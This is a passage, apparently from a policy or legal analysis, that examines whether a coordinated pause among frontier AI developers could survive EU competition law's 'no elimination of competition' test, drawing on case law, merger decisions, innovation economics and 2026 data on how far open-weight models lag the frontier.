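EU courts consider competition inside and outside an agreement together. In the 2002 shipping judgment, the Court of First Instance explained that strong competition from one source can compensate for weak competition from the other. The more an agreement restricts competition among its parties, the stronger competition from outsiders must be, and the larger the parties' combined market share, the stronger the threat of new entry must be. This resembles the sliding scale under the second condition, but it weighs sources of competition against each other rather than against benefits.

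The shipping lines claimed that they still competed with one another. A member could depart from the agreed rates through "independent action", but it had to give the agreement's secretariat ten days' notice, which allowed the others to do the same or persuade it not to. Members did so only 824 times in 1993, when they carried about 1.5 million containers. The lines also claimed to compete on service. The court replied that quality mattered less than price in this market because the members' services were interchangeable, so differences in quality could not make up for the loss of price competition.

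Under that reasoning, each parameter's importance depends on what customers value. If customers choose AI models mainly for their abilities, price competition is a poor substitute for competition to build better models. It is a better substitute if most customers are satisfied with what existing models can do and care mainly about price.

Competition from outside the shipping agreement was weak, even though the outsiders' share of the direct route between northern Europe and the United States grew from 18.9% in 1992 to 30.4% in 1994. The members had raised many customers' prices by 30% to 100%, and one customer's by 175%, so some loss of business was inevitable. The four main outsiders had a combined share of 27.7% in the first quarter of 1993 but only 24.7% over the whole year, and they added no significant capacity. The largest, Evergreen, had been expected to join the agreement. It stayed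 in regular contact with some members and knew their pricing policy well enough to follow it. An AI developer that declines to sign a pause but attends the signatories' meetings and adjusts its own plans to theirs would be a similarly weak competitor.

Potential competition did not help the shipping lines' case either. The two companies that entered the route after the agreement took effect joined it. The members also kept spare capacity, which they could have used against a newcomer that stayed independent. Similarly, developers who paused training would still own their data centres, and an investor thinking of backing a new rival would know that they could resume training.

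The court criticised the Commission for concluding that competition was eliminated only because the members could stop competing with one another and held a large share of the market. The court held that, in principle, the Commission also had to examine potential competition first. The decision stood because the Commission had gone on to examine outside competition. The court dismissed the shipping lines' challenge on the fourth condition alone and did not consider the other three.

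The agreement in *Matra Hachette* met the no-elimination condition. Ford and Volkswagen planned a joint factory in Portugal to make a multi-purpose vehicle, and the Commission exempted their agreement in 1992. Matra, the leading supplier of such vehicles in Europe, challenged the exemption. It predicted that the factory would account for between 54% and 86% of the market segment by 1995 and that excess capacity would drive competitors away. The Commission expected the factory to reduce Matra's share from just under 50% to 21%. The Court of First Instance accepted that the project would stimulate competition. It also noted that Ford and Volkswagen would sell their vehicles separately, under their own brands.

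Like Ford and Volkswagen, AI developers in a pause would continue to sell separately, but their agreement would delay new products, whereas the joint venture added one. *Matra Hachette* is also a limited precedent because the court checked only whether the Commission had made a manifest error. The judgment therefore confirms that the Commission was entitled to exempt the joint venture, but not that it had to.

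### Elimination compared with dominance

A company or group is dominant if it can act largely independently of its competitors, customers and consumers. EU courts usually treat a market share above 50% as evidence of dominance. Eliminating competition is a narrower concept than dominance, so an agreement can give its parties a dominant position and still qualify for the exemption. The Court of First Instance said so in 2002 and again in its 2003 judgment on the successor agreement, whose members held about 60% of the market from 1994 to 1996. It pointed out that EU law prohibits only the abuse of a dominant position.

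Developers with a combined 60% of the market would therefore not fail the fourth condition for that reason alone. An authority would still have to examine the remaining competition. The developers might meet the condition if the other 40% belonged to companies with their own chips, money and research teams, but probably not if it belonged to small companies that could not expand.

The two concepts also differ in how they treat competition among the parties. The court held in 2003 that such competition can be a reason not to assess companies as a group. Once an authority assesses them as a group, however, only pressure from outside the group determines whether it is dominant. Under the fourth condition, competition among the parties still counts. Developers who pause training while competing hard on price could cite that competition when claiming the exemption, even though it would not disprove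 their joint dominance.

Meeting the fourth condition would not protect a dominant group from the separate ban on abuse of dominance. In the European Commission's view, Article 101(3) cannot exempt an agreement that is an abuse of a dominant position. For example, if dominant developers used a pause agreement to stop an outsider from buying chips, the agreement would probably be unlawful despite their safety aims.

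### Market share and other evidence

*European Superleague* is the most authoritative of these judgments because it comes from the Grand Chamber of the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. The Court held that the fourth condition requires examining how competition works in the market, both quantitatively and qualitatively. A sizeable combined market share may indicate that the companies in an agreement can eliminate competition, but it is one factor among several. A court may also consider whether the agreement closes off one form of competition or one route into the market while leaving others open. An industry's special features can matter if they are decisive for the outcome.

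The Court found that the approval rules let FIFA and UEFA prevent any competition in organising football tournaments. It left the final decision to the Madrid court that had referred the case, but the legal scholar Marco Colino concludes that the Court all but ruled out an exemption.

The Court was more open-minded about the rules on television and other commercial rights. Those rules ended all competition among sellers, because only FIFA and UEFA could market the rights. But broadcasters might still compete to buy them, particularly in an open and impartial auction, and the Madrid court had to establish how real that competition was. AI developers could make little use of this argument, because any number of customers can use the same AI model, while broadcasters compete for rights that are often exclusive.

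This judgment is in some tension with paragraph 110 of the 2004 Guidelines. The Court asked whether an agreement lets the parties eliminate "all actual competition", and it treated surviving forms of competition as relevant. The Commission's view is that an agreement fails the condition if it eliminates even one of the most important forms. The Court's interpretation prevails where the two conflict. But the Court described surviving forms of competition only as a potential factor, and it did not consider an agreement that stops innovation while leaving price competition intact. Developers have a better argument against paragraph 110 since the judgment, but relying on it would still be risky.

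The Court also confirmed that a court may conclude that a party has met its burden of proof if its case is strong enough to require a convincing reply and the other side offers none. Developers might make such a case with a detailed study of outsiders' computing capacity and release plans, but general statements that AI is a competitive industry would not be enough.

### Petit's criticism of the 2004 Guidelines

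In *A Critical Review of the Guidelines on the Application of Article 81(3)*, the competition lawyer Nicolas Petit argues that the Commission's treatment of the fourth condition is logically flawed. Under Article 101(1), an authority decides whether an agreement appreciably restricts competition by looking at factors such as market shares, the strength of competitors and barriers to entry. Under the fourth condition, the Commission looks at much the same factors to judge how far the agreement reduces competition. Petit infers that almost any agreement that restricts competition would then also eliminate it. If so, the exemption would be useless, because it exists for agreements that restrict competition.

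Petit is right that the European Commission considers overlapping factors when it assesses whether an agreement restricts competition and whether it eliminates competition. Both assessments cover the position of the parties, their competitors, buyers, potential entrants and entry barriers. But the two tests can use the same kind of evidence and still set different thresholds. An agreement can restrict competition if the parties have some market power, even if they have less than a dominant company. It can eliminate competition only if the parties are free of real competitive pressure.

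An agreement can restrict competition without eliminating it. The Commission found that Ford and Volkswagen's joint venture restricted competition, but exempted it anyway and won in court. Competition also survives in the Commission's hypothetical example of appliance makers. Restrictions by object require no proof of effects, so finding one does not show that competition has been eliminated.

Petit's criticism has more force in markets where competition is already weak, and frontier AI may be one. The Commission says that a slight further reduction may be enough to eliminate competition in such markets, but does not say how slight. An agreement just harmful enough to fall under Article 101(1) could therefore fail the fourth condition for nearly the same reason. The case law on dominance provides some protection, since a court would not accept that competition had been eliminated merely because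 a few companies held most of the market. The reference to "all effective competition" in *European Superleague* also helps, but it gives developers no way to measure how much competition they must leave.

Petit wants the fourth condition to be a "last-look" safeguard that catches only egregious restrictions. He proposes that competition should probably count as eliminated in either of two situations:

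- the parties hold an entrenched dominant position, individually or together;
- they coordinate a large range of competition parameters, or the most important ones, among which he lists price, output and investment in research and development.

These benchmarks would be easier to apply than the Commission's method, but the one based on dominance fits poorly with the shipping judgments, in which the court refused to equate dominance with elimination. The benchmarks would also do little to help a pause among the leading developers, who might well be dominant as a group and would be coordinating investment in research and development. The developers could reply that they were coordinating only one of the important parameters, because they still set their prices and output independently. Petit's proposal would be more likely to help a narrow compute cap or a short release delay, particularly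 if the parties faced strong competitors outside the agreement.

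## How competition in innovation is assessed

Market shares measure sales of existing products, so they are a poor guide to competition to develop the next one. A developer with 5% of today's customers may be well ahead of one with 40% in developing a better model. To judge whether a slowdown agreement would eliminate competition in innovation, an authority has to find out who is doing comparable research, how capable they are and how much of that work the agreement would stop. The European Commission developed its methods for this mostly in merger cases and in its guidance on joint research and licensing.

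### From product markets to innovation spaces

An authority usually begins by defining the product market. In the standard test, it asks whether a single company selling all the products in a proposed market could profitably raise prices by 5% to 10%. If too many customers would switch to something else, the proposed market is too narrow. The Commission's 2024 notice on market definition also allows a test based on a fall in quality, which suits chatbots that many people use for free. Neither test works well for a product that does not exist yet.

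A technology market consists of technologies that companies license separately from any product. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 101 of the Treaty* (2026), which cover licensing agreements, an authority starts from the licensed technology and looks for alternatives that licensees would switch to if the fee rose slightly. Product markets will usually matter more for AI developers, because most of them sell access to a finished model and keep their training methods to themselves. Technology markets would matter if developers licensed those methods to one another.

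Research that has not yet produced anything for sale is harder to assign to a market. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101 of the Treaty* (2023), or the 2023 Horizontal Guidelines, distinguish between two stages. A pipeline product is advanced enough that the market it will probably enter can be identified. A model that has finished training and is undergoing safety tests would qualify. "Early innovation efforts" are not closely tied to any product, and their results may be used in several. An example is research into models that keep learning after training, which might improve chatbots, robots and drug discovery.

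For early research, the Commission compares the nature and scope of each company's work, the aims of its lines of research, the specialisation of its teams and its past results. It may also use research spending, patents or patent citations. The 2024 notice takes much the same approach. It requires an authority to work out which companies are competing to make similar discoveries, but not to treat early research as a market with buyers and sellers.

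An innovation space is a group of related research targets that can be wider than a single product market. The Commission used the term in its 2017 decision on the merger of chemical companies Dow and DuPont. The idea suits general-purpose AI because one training run can improve products in many markets. An authority could treat "models that carry out long software tasks" as an innovation space even if banks, game studios and hospitals buy the resulting products in separate markets.

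The European Commission says it will normally examine a licensing agreement's effects in existing product and technology markets, where research counts as a source of potential competition. It may assess innovation separately in highly innovative markets with frequent and significant research, if the agreement affects work on new products. It then considers whether "a sufficient number of competing R&D projects" will remain. Frontier AI fits the description of a highly innovative market well, but the Commission's guidance is about licences and does not say how many projects are sufficient.

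In its 2023 Horizontal Guidelines, the European Commission applies the fourth condition for joint research to "products or technologies" and says that an authority must take the effect on innovation competition into account. Developers therefore could not avoid scrutiny of that effect by defining the market as the sale of existing chatbots.

### Joint research and limits on independent research

A block exemption is a regulation that exempts a category of agreements in advance, so companies need not prove the four conditions case by case. The 2023 research block exemption covers joint research, research that one company pays another to do, and joint use of the results. All parties must normally have full access to the final results. If the parties are competitors, their combined market share may not exceed 25% when they sign. No share limit applies to research that would create entirely new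 demand or is not yet closely related to a product, because there is no existing market in which to measure the parties' shares.

A coordinated pause does not fit this category, since the parties agree to do less research and not to do any together. Developers might try to combine a pause with a joint safety project. Article 8(a) of the regulation limits how far that could go. The whole agreement loses the block exemption if it restricts a party's freedom to do other research:

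- in an unconnected field, at any time; or
- in the same field or a connected one, after the joint project has ended.

By implication, the parties may restrict independent research in the same or a connected field while the joint project is running. Suppose four developers set up a two-year project on detecting deception in AI models. They could promise not to run rival detection projects during those two years. To ban large training runs as well, they would have to argue that making models more capable is connected to detecting deception. They could argue this because researchers study deception in the models that training produces, but it would be a risky basis for a whole agreement. The leading developers might also exceed the 25% limit.

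Calling the arrangement a research project would not protect it if its main purpose were something else. The European Commission treats a research agreement as a restriction by object if its real purpose is to restrict technical development, as in a cartel of carmakers over emission-cleaning technology. Its examples include using such an agreement to delay the market entry of new products. A genuine safety project that modestly restricts duplicate work therefore carries much less legal risk than a pause with a safety project attached.

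The Commission can also withdraw the block exemption from a particular agreement that substantially restricts innovation competition, for instance where few comparable independent projects exist. A 2022 draft of the regulation would have required at least three competing research efforts for some agreements. The Commission dropped that requirement from the final version. It would have been hard to apply, since companies seldom know what their rivals are working on in secret.

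Two hypothetical cases in the 2023 Horizontal Guidelines show how much the number of projects matters. In one, companies A and B have each built a prototype of a new electronic component and expect to launch in about 18 months. They agree to develop only A's prototype, which would then reach the market in less than a year. Nobody else is developing a substitute. The Commission expects the agreement to fail the Article 101(3) test because the time saved would probably not make up for the loss of B's prototype and of competition between the two companies. It bases this on the second condition, a fair share for consumers, and does not assess the fourth, no elimination of competition.

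In the other case, two makers of a vehicle component, with market shares of 15% and 20%, merge their efforts to improve the component in a joint venture. Three other significant manufacturers remain. The component's life cycle is only three to five years, and one of the major manufacturers has introduced a new version in each of the past three years. The Commission considers the joint venture unlikely to eliminate competition in the market or in innovation.

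A pause differs from the second case, in which both component makers keep trying to improve the product. The parties to a pause stop contributing to innovation, so outsiders would have to supply nearly all the competition. This weakens any argument by developers, based on the second case, that three capable rivals with a record of innovation are enough.

The licensing rules raise a separate problem for agreements to share safety techniques. The European Commission considers that competitors restrict competition in innovation if they promise each other all future improvements to their technologies and neither can then gain a technological lead. A promise to share methods for detecting dangerous behaviour would probably do little harm to competition, but a promise to share every training improvement would remove much of the reward for finding one. It is harder to assess techniques that improve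 both safety and performance, such as a training method that makes a model more truthful and more useful.

### Dow/DuPont

The most detailed EU assessment of innovation competition concerned pesticides. In March 2017 the Commission cleared the merger of Dow and DuPont, two American chemical companies, on condition that they sell a large part of DuPont's pesticide business. The legal test was whether the merger would significantly impede effective competition, which is easier to prove than elimination of competition. The Commission's methods are still useful, but a similar finding against a slowdown agreement would not by itself prove that the agreement failed the fourth condition.

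Only five companies worked at every stage of pesticide innovation worldwide, from discovering a molecule to selling the product: BASF, Bayer, Syngenta, Dow and DuPont. According to AA Farmer's *Commission clears merger between Dow and DuPont, subject to conditions*, a reprint of the Commission's announcement, other competitors had limited or no research abilities, and barriers to entry were very high. The merger of Dow and DuPont would have reduced the five to four.

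The Commission looked for overlapping research at two levels. The economic consultancy AlixPartners (2018) explains that the Commission first divided the industry into innovation spaces, each a group of crop and pest combinations. Within each space, it compared the companies' early pipeline products and "lines of research". A line of research meant the scientists, patents, equipment and classes of chemicals that a company devoted to a particular discovery target. It then assessed innovation across the whole industry. The Advisory Committee on Mergers (2017), a body of national officials, considered harm to innovation at both levels.

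These spaces were much wider than the markets in which farmers bought pesticides. In a related case, the European Commission assessed those markets by country, crop and pest and, for herbicides, by time of application. But a company trying to discover a new pesticide looks for a molecule it can sell in many countries and perhaps for several crops, so its real competitors are the other companies looking for similar molecules.

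The merging companies' own documents were probably the strongest evidence. The companies had told investors that they would eliminate "duplicative R&D programs". AlixPartners reports that Giulio Federico, an economist at the Commission, later said the planned research cuts had largely driven the case. When two companies are both looking for better insecticides, they may well regard one search as waste, even though farmers benefit from the competition between them.

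The Commission also examined patents, and the result depended heavily on how it counted them. Dow and DuPont said they had filed between 20% and 30% of the industry's patent applications from 1990 to 2015, which put them behind Bayer and BASF. The Commission looked only at 2000 to 2015, excluded patents on mixtures of existing ingredients and measured quality by how often other companies cited a patent. On that basis, the two companies' combined share of the best patents in herbicides and insecticides ranged from 40–50% to 60–70%. BASF, a market leader by sales, had between 0% and 5% of these patents.

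Past mergers supplied a third kind of evidence. The number of companies searching for new pesticides in the United States and Europe fell from 51 in 1960 to 17 in 1990 and six in 2010. Research spending and the number of active ingredients in development also fell during parts of that period. AlixPartners rightly doubts that mergers were the cause, since regulation also became stricter and raised the cost of launching a product. Only about a quarter of the customers the Commission contacted expected the merged company to launch fewer active ingredients than Dow and DuPont would have separately.

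The Commission then asked whether BASF, Bayer and Syngenta would do more research to make up for the cuts. It concluded they would not, because they had different strengths, limited capacity and little incentive to compete that aggressively. It also noted that the same large investors held shares in several agrochemical companies. According to Petit (2018), it treated these holdings as an "element of context" for the whole assessment. AI companies have ownership links too. Google, for example, competes with Anthropic and has invested in it.

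To win approval, Dow and DuPont agreed to sell DuPont's main herbicides for cereals and several other crops, its insecticides for fruit and vegetables, the factories that made them and almost all of DuPont's global research organisation. The European Commission's *Commission conditionally clears FMC’s acquisition of parts of DuPont’s crop protection business* (2017) identifies the buyer as FMC, which Petit lists among the companies that had earlier given up discovering pesticides. The sale was meant to restore a fifth company able to innovate at every stage, and a new competitor needed scientists, laboratories and unfinished projects as well as patents to do that.

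Critics thought the Commission had gone too far. The consultancy RBB argued in *An innovative leap into the theoretical abyss* (2017) that the Commission had departed from earlier cases by predicting a general fall in research instead of the loss of particular products. Landman warns that without limits on such theories, authorities could intervene almost anywhere. He would normally require either specific future products that would compete or a deal that blocks market entry. The US Department of Justice also investigated the merger's effect on innovation but found no basis for a similar conclusion in the United States. Nobody estimated how much innovation farmers would lose, although authorities routinely estimate price effects.

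The criticism has less force against a coordinated pause. In a merger, an authority has to predict that the merged company will choose to do less research. The parties to a pause promise to do less, and their contract describes what they will stop. It is still uncertain how much their research would have achieved and whether outsiders would replace it.

Slowdown agreements also compare well with mergers because they leave developers able to compete later. A merger permanently puts both research teams under one management, while each developer in a pause keeps its own staff, chips and plans. But an idle team does not exert much competitive pressure during the pause.

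### Bayer/Monsanto and the revised merger guidelines

When the Commission reviewed Bayer's purchase of Monsanto, an American seed and pesticide company, it extended its reasoning in Dow/DuPont to other products. The law firm Shearman & Sterling (2018) notes that the Commission required large divestitures in seeds, pesticides and digital agriculture before approving the deal in March 2018. Digital agriculture, software that advises farmers on planting and spraying, was a young industry, so current sales were a poor guide to future competition. By contrast, the Commission had cleared ChemChina's purchase of Syngenta a year earlier without finding any problem for innovation in pesticides.

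Dow and DuPont did not challenge the Commission in court, so no judge ruled on the theory in that case. An earlier judgment offers the theory some support. A European Commission (2018) speech points out that in *Deutsche Börse* (2015), a case about a blocked merger of stock exchanges, the General Court accepted concerns about innovation that did not relate only to particular pipeline products.

The Commission has made innovation a central part of its merger policy. According to EUbusiness' *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026), it adopted new guidelines in December 2026 for mergers notified after 1 January 2027. They include detailed guidance on innovation and investment and, for the first time, on "killer acquisitions", in which a company buys a young rival and shuts down its research. They also allow for benefits from innovation that take longer to appear.

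The draft merger guidelines published in spring 2026 show how the Commission planned to assess competition in innovation. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) reports that much of the draft codified existing practice, including Dow/DuPont and Bayer/Monsanto. According to A&O Shearman, the draft treated the loss of innovation competition as a separate kind of harm. Cleary Gottlieb's *New Draft EC Merger Guidelines* says the draft distinguished between "market-specific" and "general" innovation, which resembles the two levels in Dow/DuPont. Wolters Kluwer's *The EU's Draft Merger Guidelines and the "Innovation Shield"* calls the draft's focus on innovation "overwhelming".

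The new guidelines also contain an "Innovation Shield" for mergers that are unlikely to harm innovation. McDermott's *A new era for EU merger control* describes one of five situations in the draft, in which one company's research project overlaps with the other's existing business, their combined market share is no more than 40%, and at least three competitors have independent research projects.

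None of this binds an authority applying Article 101(3), and a pause by several leading developers is very different from the purchase of a start-up. Still, the draft contains one of the few published numbers in this area. Developers with fewer than three independent research rivals outside their agreement would find it hard to claim that the Commission's policy supported them.

### The economics of rivalry and innovation

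The belief that rivalry promotes innovation underlies both the merger cases and the Commission's strict view of the fourth condition. Economists have debated this belief since at least 1942, when Joseph Schumpeter emphasised the advantages of large companies in concentrated industries. As AlixPartners summarises his argument, such companies are better able to capture the benefits of research, and the reward of temporary market power makes research worth paying for.

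Kenneth Arrow, by contrast, argued in 1962 that a monopolist has less to gain from a new product than a newcomer does, because the product partly replaces sales it already has. Suppose a monopolist earns €10 million a year from its current product, and a better one would earn €15 million. The monopolist gains only €5 million a year by developing it, while a newcomer gains the full €15 million. By this reasoning, leading AI developers have a stronger incentive to build a new model when they fear that a rival will otherwise take their customers.

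Carl Shapiro showed in 2011 that the two arguments can be combined. Innovation benefits from "contestability", the chance to win profitable sales from rivals, and from "appropriability", the innovator's ability to keep the rewards. It can also benefit from synergies when companies combine complementary skills. In pesticides, the Commission found that strong patents already protected innovators, so a merger would not much increase their rewards. AI developers have weaker protection, because rivals can study a published method or train their own models on a leader's answers. They could therefore argue that some cooperation would encourage investment. That might justify sharing research costs, but it is no reason to expect that stopping research would lead to more of it.

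In 2005, Philippe Aghion and four co-authors found that innovation among British companies rose with competition up to a point and then fell, forming an inverted U. They used data from 1973 to 1994, measuring competition by profit margins and innovation by patents weighted by citations. They explained the pattern by the technological gap between competitors. Companies that are level with each other innovate to escape competition, but a company that has fallen behind may give up if strong competition would leave it little profit even after it caught up.

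Dow and DuPont relied on this finding, and the Commission dismissed it as a specific theoretical model that did not apply to their merger. Developers would have even more trouble relying on it, because the leading American companies are closely matched, and competition should encourage innovation most among such companies. The study also examined how much companies choose to innovate as competition changes, and did not cover agreements that forbid them to innovate.

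In 2017 Giulio Federico, Gregor Langus and Tommaso Valletti, who was then the Commission's chief economist, published a model designed for mergers. In the model, a company's research reduces its rivals' expected profits, since a rival earns less if it must share the market for a new product. A company acting alone ignores that loss, but two companies that merge take into account the loss each would cause the other, so they do less research. Other companies respond by doing more, but generally not enough to make up the difference.

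In a simple example, companies A and B each have a 50% chance of developing a new product. A company that succeeds alone earns €100 million, but if both succeed, competition leaves each with €20 million. Raising A's chance of success by one percentage point increases its expected income by €0.6 million and reduces B's by €0.4 million. Deciding alone, A would spend up to €0.6 million on that improvement. If the two companies decided on research together but still competed on price, the improvement would be worth only €0.2 million to them combined.

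A merger can also encourage research, an effect that Federico, Langus and Valletti included in a longer paper in 2018. The merged company sets the prices of both new products, so it earns more if both projects succeed than two competitors would. In their simulations, this effect was too weak to prevent an overall fall in research. Developers in a slowdown agreement would not have even this partial offset, because they would still have to set prices independently.

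Other economists dispute how general the result is. Vincenzo Denicolò and Michele Polo showed in 2018 that, in the same model, a merger can increase innovation by ending duplicate research, particularly when an innovation is very valuable and extra spending on one project keeps raising its chance of success. Marc Bourreau, Bruno Jullien and Yassine Lefouili found that a merger can either increase or reduce innovation when innovation raises demand for a product. Claude d'Aspremont and Alexis Jacquemin had already shown in 1988 that competitors who coordinate research may do more of it if each benefits greatly from the other's discoveries.

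Evidence from actual mergers is also disputed. In an October 2026 blog post for the consumer organisation BEUC, *Too lenient EU merger control has led to less innovation*, Barbini and Renié concluded that mergers had on average reduced innovation and increased markups. Richard Gilbert was more cautious in an older review of the theory, quoted by AlixPartners, writing that economists have many models and that the right one depends on the market.

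These disagreements give developers only limited help, because the models that favour cooperation assume that companies use the money they save, or the knowledge they share, to do more or better research. A joint safety project might meet that assumption, but a pause on capabilities research would not unless developers could show that they moved staff and computing power to something that users value.

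### A worked example

Suppose three developers work independently, and each has a 50% chance of making an important advance within a year. The chance that all three fail is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 87.5%. If a compute cap reduces each developer's chance to 30%, the chance that all three fail rises to 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34.3%, and the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 65.7%.

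| | No cap (50% each) | Cap (30% each) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one developer succeeds within a year | 87.5% | 65.7% |
| At least two succeed within a year | 50.0% | 21.6% |
| Average number of successes in a year | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| At least one succeeds within two years | 98.4% | 88.2% |

On these assumptions, two years under the cap offer about the same chance of an advance as one year without it, but the chance that two developers succeed falls by more than half. Customers can choose between improved models only if more than one company has built one, so looking only at the first row would underestimate the harm to competition.

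But none of these figures measures rivalry directly. A single company that owned three laboratories, each with a 50% chance of success, would also have an 87.5% chance of at least one success. Yet it would face no competitor and could delay release as long as it liked. The fourth condition protects competition between companies, so an authority could not treat 65.7% as the share of competition that survives.

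The assumption of independence also overstates the benefit of having three developers. If all three use the same method and it fails, they fail together. At the extreme, if they always succeeded or failed together, three developers would have the same 50% chance as one. A cap that pushed them towards different methods could make their results more independent, which would reduce the cap's effect.

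The example also assumes that the cap changes each developer's chance by a fixed amount, but each would respond to the cap and to the others. A developer might spend more on algorithms because it could no longer win through size, or it might relax because nobody could outspend it. Outsiders might speed up. The calculation also treats a small improvement in speed and a major new ability as equal, and it counts a dangerous ability as a success. The first two conditions address whether avoiding such an ability benefits users, but an authority should at least know which kinds of advance the cap would prevent.

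### Measuring innovation competition in frontier AI

An authority that followed the method of Dow/DuPont would begin by listing each developer's lines of research. For AI, a line of research would consist of a team, computing power, data and code used for a goal such as more efficient training or longer unsupervised tasks. The authority would then identify which of these the agreement stops, which it slows and which it leaves unaffected. Five developers might be working on efficient training but only two on a new way of giving models long-term memory. An agreement between those two could eliminate competition in memory research even if the wider industry remained competitive.

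No single measure would show how strong each project is:

| Measure | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Who can afford a frontier model | It ignores efficiency, and a cap equalises it by design |
| Research staff | Who has kept a capable team | Job titles vary, and AI does some of the work |
| Release intervals | How quickly developers respond to one another | Companies choose dates for marketing or testing reasons |
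| Internal roadmaps | What each developer planned before the agreement | Plans are often optimistic and change quickly |
| Patents | Inventions that companies chose to disclose | Developers keep many training methods secret |
| Share of sales | Who sells today's models | It lags behind research |

Training compute is the easiest measure to compare, and it is likely to attract too much attention. An authority should adjust it for efficiency to estimate effective compute. It should also separate compute used for training and experiments from compute used to serve customers, because a popular chatbot can occupy many chips without making its owner better at research.

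Staff numbers also need careful interpretation. The Dow/DuPont remedy included the research organisation because a competitor needs people who can make the next discovery, as it does in AI. But a team of 50 that invents new training methods may matter more than 500 engineers who adapt an existing model for customers. During a pause, an authority should check whether capabilities researchers have left the company or have moved to safety work, since those who moved could return.

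Release intervals can reveal rivalry if one developer regularly brings forward a launch after another announces a new model. The average interval is less informative, because a company that releases ten small updates a year is not necessarily more innovative than one that releases a major model every nine months. A developer could also release more often during a pause by splitting the same improvements into smaller updates. Training completion dates would be better evidence, though outsiders rarely know them.

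Patents are probably the worst of the usual measures of innovation for the AI industry. In pesticides, a company needs a patent to protect a molecule that competitors could otherwise copy. AI developers can protect a training method by keeping it secret, so a small patent portfolio may be no guide to the quality of their research. The patent dispute in Dow/DuPont also shows that either side can easily choose dates and categories that favour its case.

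Internal roadmaps and budgets are the most valuable evidence because they show what each developer intended to do without the agreement. An authority could compare a developer's plans from before and after the talks to see which training runs had been dropped. Documents written after lawyers became involved deserve less weight. Plans can also help the developers, for example by showing that a company would have postponed a model anyway to improve its security.

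Developers cannot easily collect this evidence before they sign, because showing one another their roadmaps would reveal plans that competitors should keep secret and could itself infringe Article 101. The European Commission accepts an exchange of sensitive information only if it is objectively necessary for a lawful agreement and proportionate to its aims. It would be safer for each developer to give its plans to an independent expert, who would compare them and tell the developers only whether enough competing research would remain.

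## Rival developers outside the agreement

If Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI paused together, competition to build the next model would have to come from developers that had not signed. The shipping lines lost their case partly because the outsiders in their market followed the members' prices and added no significant capacity. AI developers outside the agreement are in a stronger position, but the best of them are months behind the leaders.

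### The frontier in late 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell the most capable models. They are closed developers, meaning they keep a model's weights secret and sell access to it over the internet. In late October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates from many separate tests. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, the closest Google had come to the frontier since February, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Less than three weeks later, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The newsletter Interconnects counts only four substantive providers of closed models, so a pact among four companies could cover nearly all of the closed frontier.

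The likely outsiders include Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI (known abroad as Z.ai) in China, Mistral in France and Amazon in the United States. Most of them release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came close to the top in October. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58, while Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each had 53.

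*Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets*, a study by Küsters and Kullas (2026) for the think tank cep, describes competition between model developers as "multi-polar" and stronger than they had expected two years earlier. It finds much more concentration among suppliers of chips and cloud infrastructure. Nvidia had between 80% and 92% of the market for AI chips, depending on the segment. In the second quarter of 2025, Amazon had 30% of the world market for cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%. These shares show who controls the inputs to AI, but an authority applying the fourth condition would also need data on each developer's sales to European customers.

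### How far behind the outsiders are

Researchers usually measure an outsider's lag by finding the first day a leader's public model scored as high on a test as the outsider's model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index for this, which puts models from different years on a common scale. On 3 December, the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The highest-scoring open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

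Other estimates cover particular skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an Epoch AI index of hacking and other cybersecurity skills. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran its own cybersecurity tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a test in which models reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. *How far behind are open models?* combines 17 tests and separates those with published questions from those with private questions.

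| Source | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, Amazon Ergo | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
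| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with public questions | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with private questions | 8–10 months |

The lag is longer on private tests, which suggests that public tests understate it. A developer can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions already in circulation, making the model look closer to the frontier than customers will find it to be. All the estimates also leave out the leaders' unreleased models. Raschka points out that the leading labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

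An outsider's lag also depends on the date of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the lag grew by a day every day after that. Because the lag rises between releases and drops when the outsider launches a new model, developers could make the competition look stronger by measuring it just after a release.

### A six-month pause in numbers

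Suppose the leaders pause for six months and the best outsider is three months behind. If the outsider keeps its pace, it catches up after three months and is three months ahead when the pause ends.

The evaluation organisation METR offers a rough measure of what users would lose. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, so any figures are approximate. Suppose that the best public models start with a time horizon of 27 hours and that time horizons double every 3.6 months. A six-month pause would then forgo 6 ÷ 3.6, or about 1.67, doublings, which would have multiplied the time horizon by 2^1.67,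 or about 3.2.

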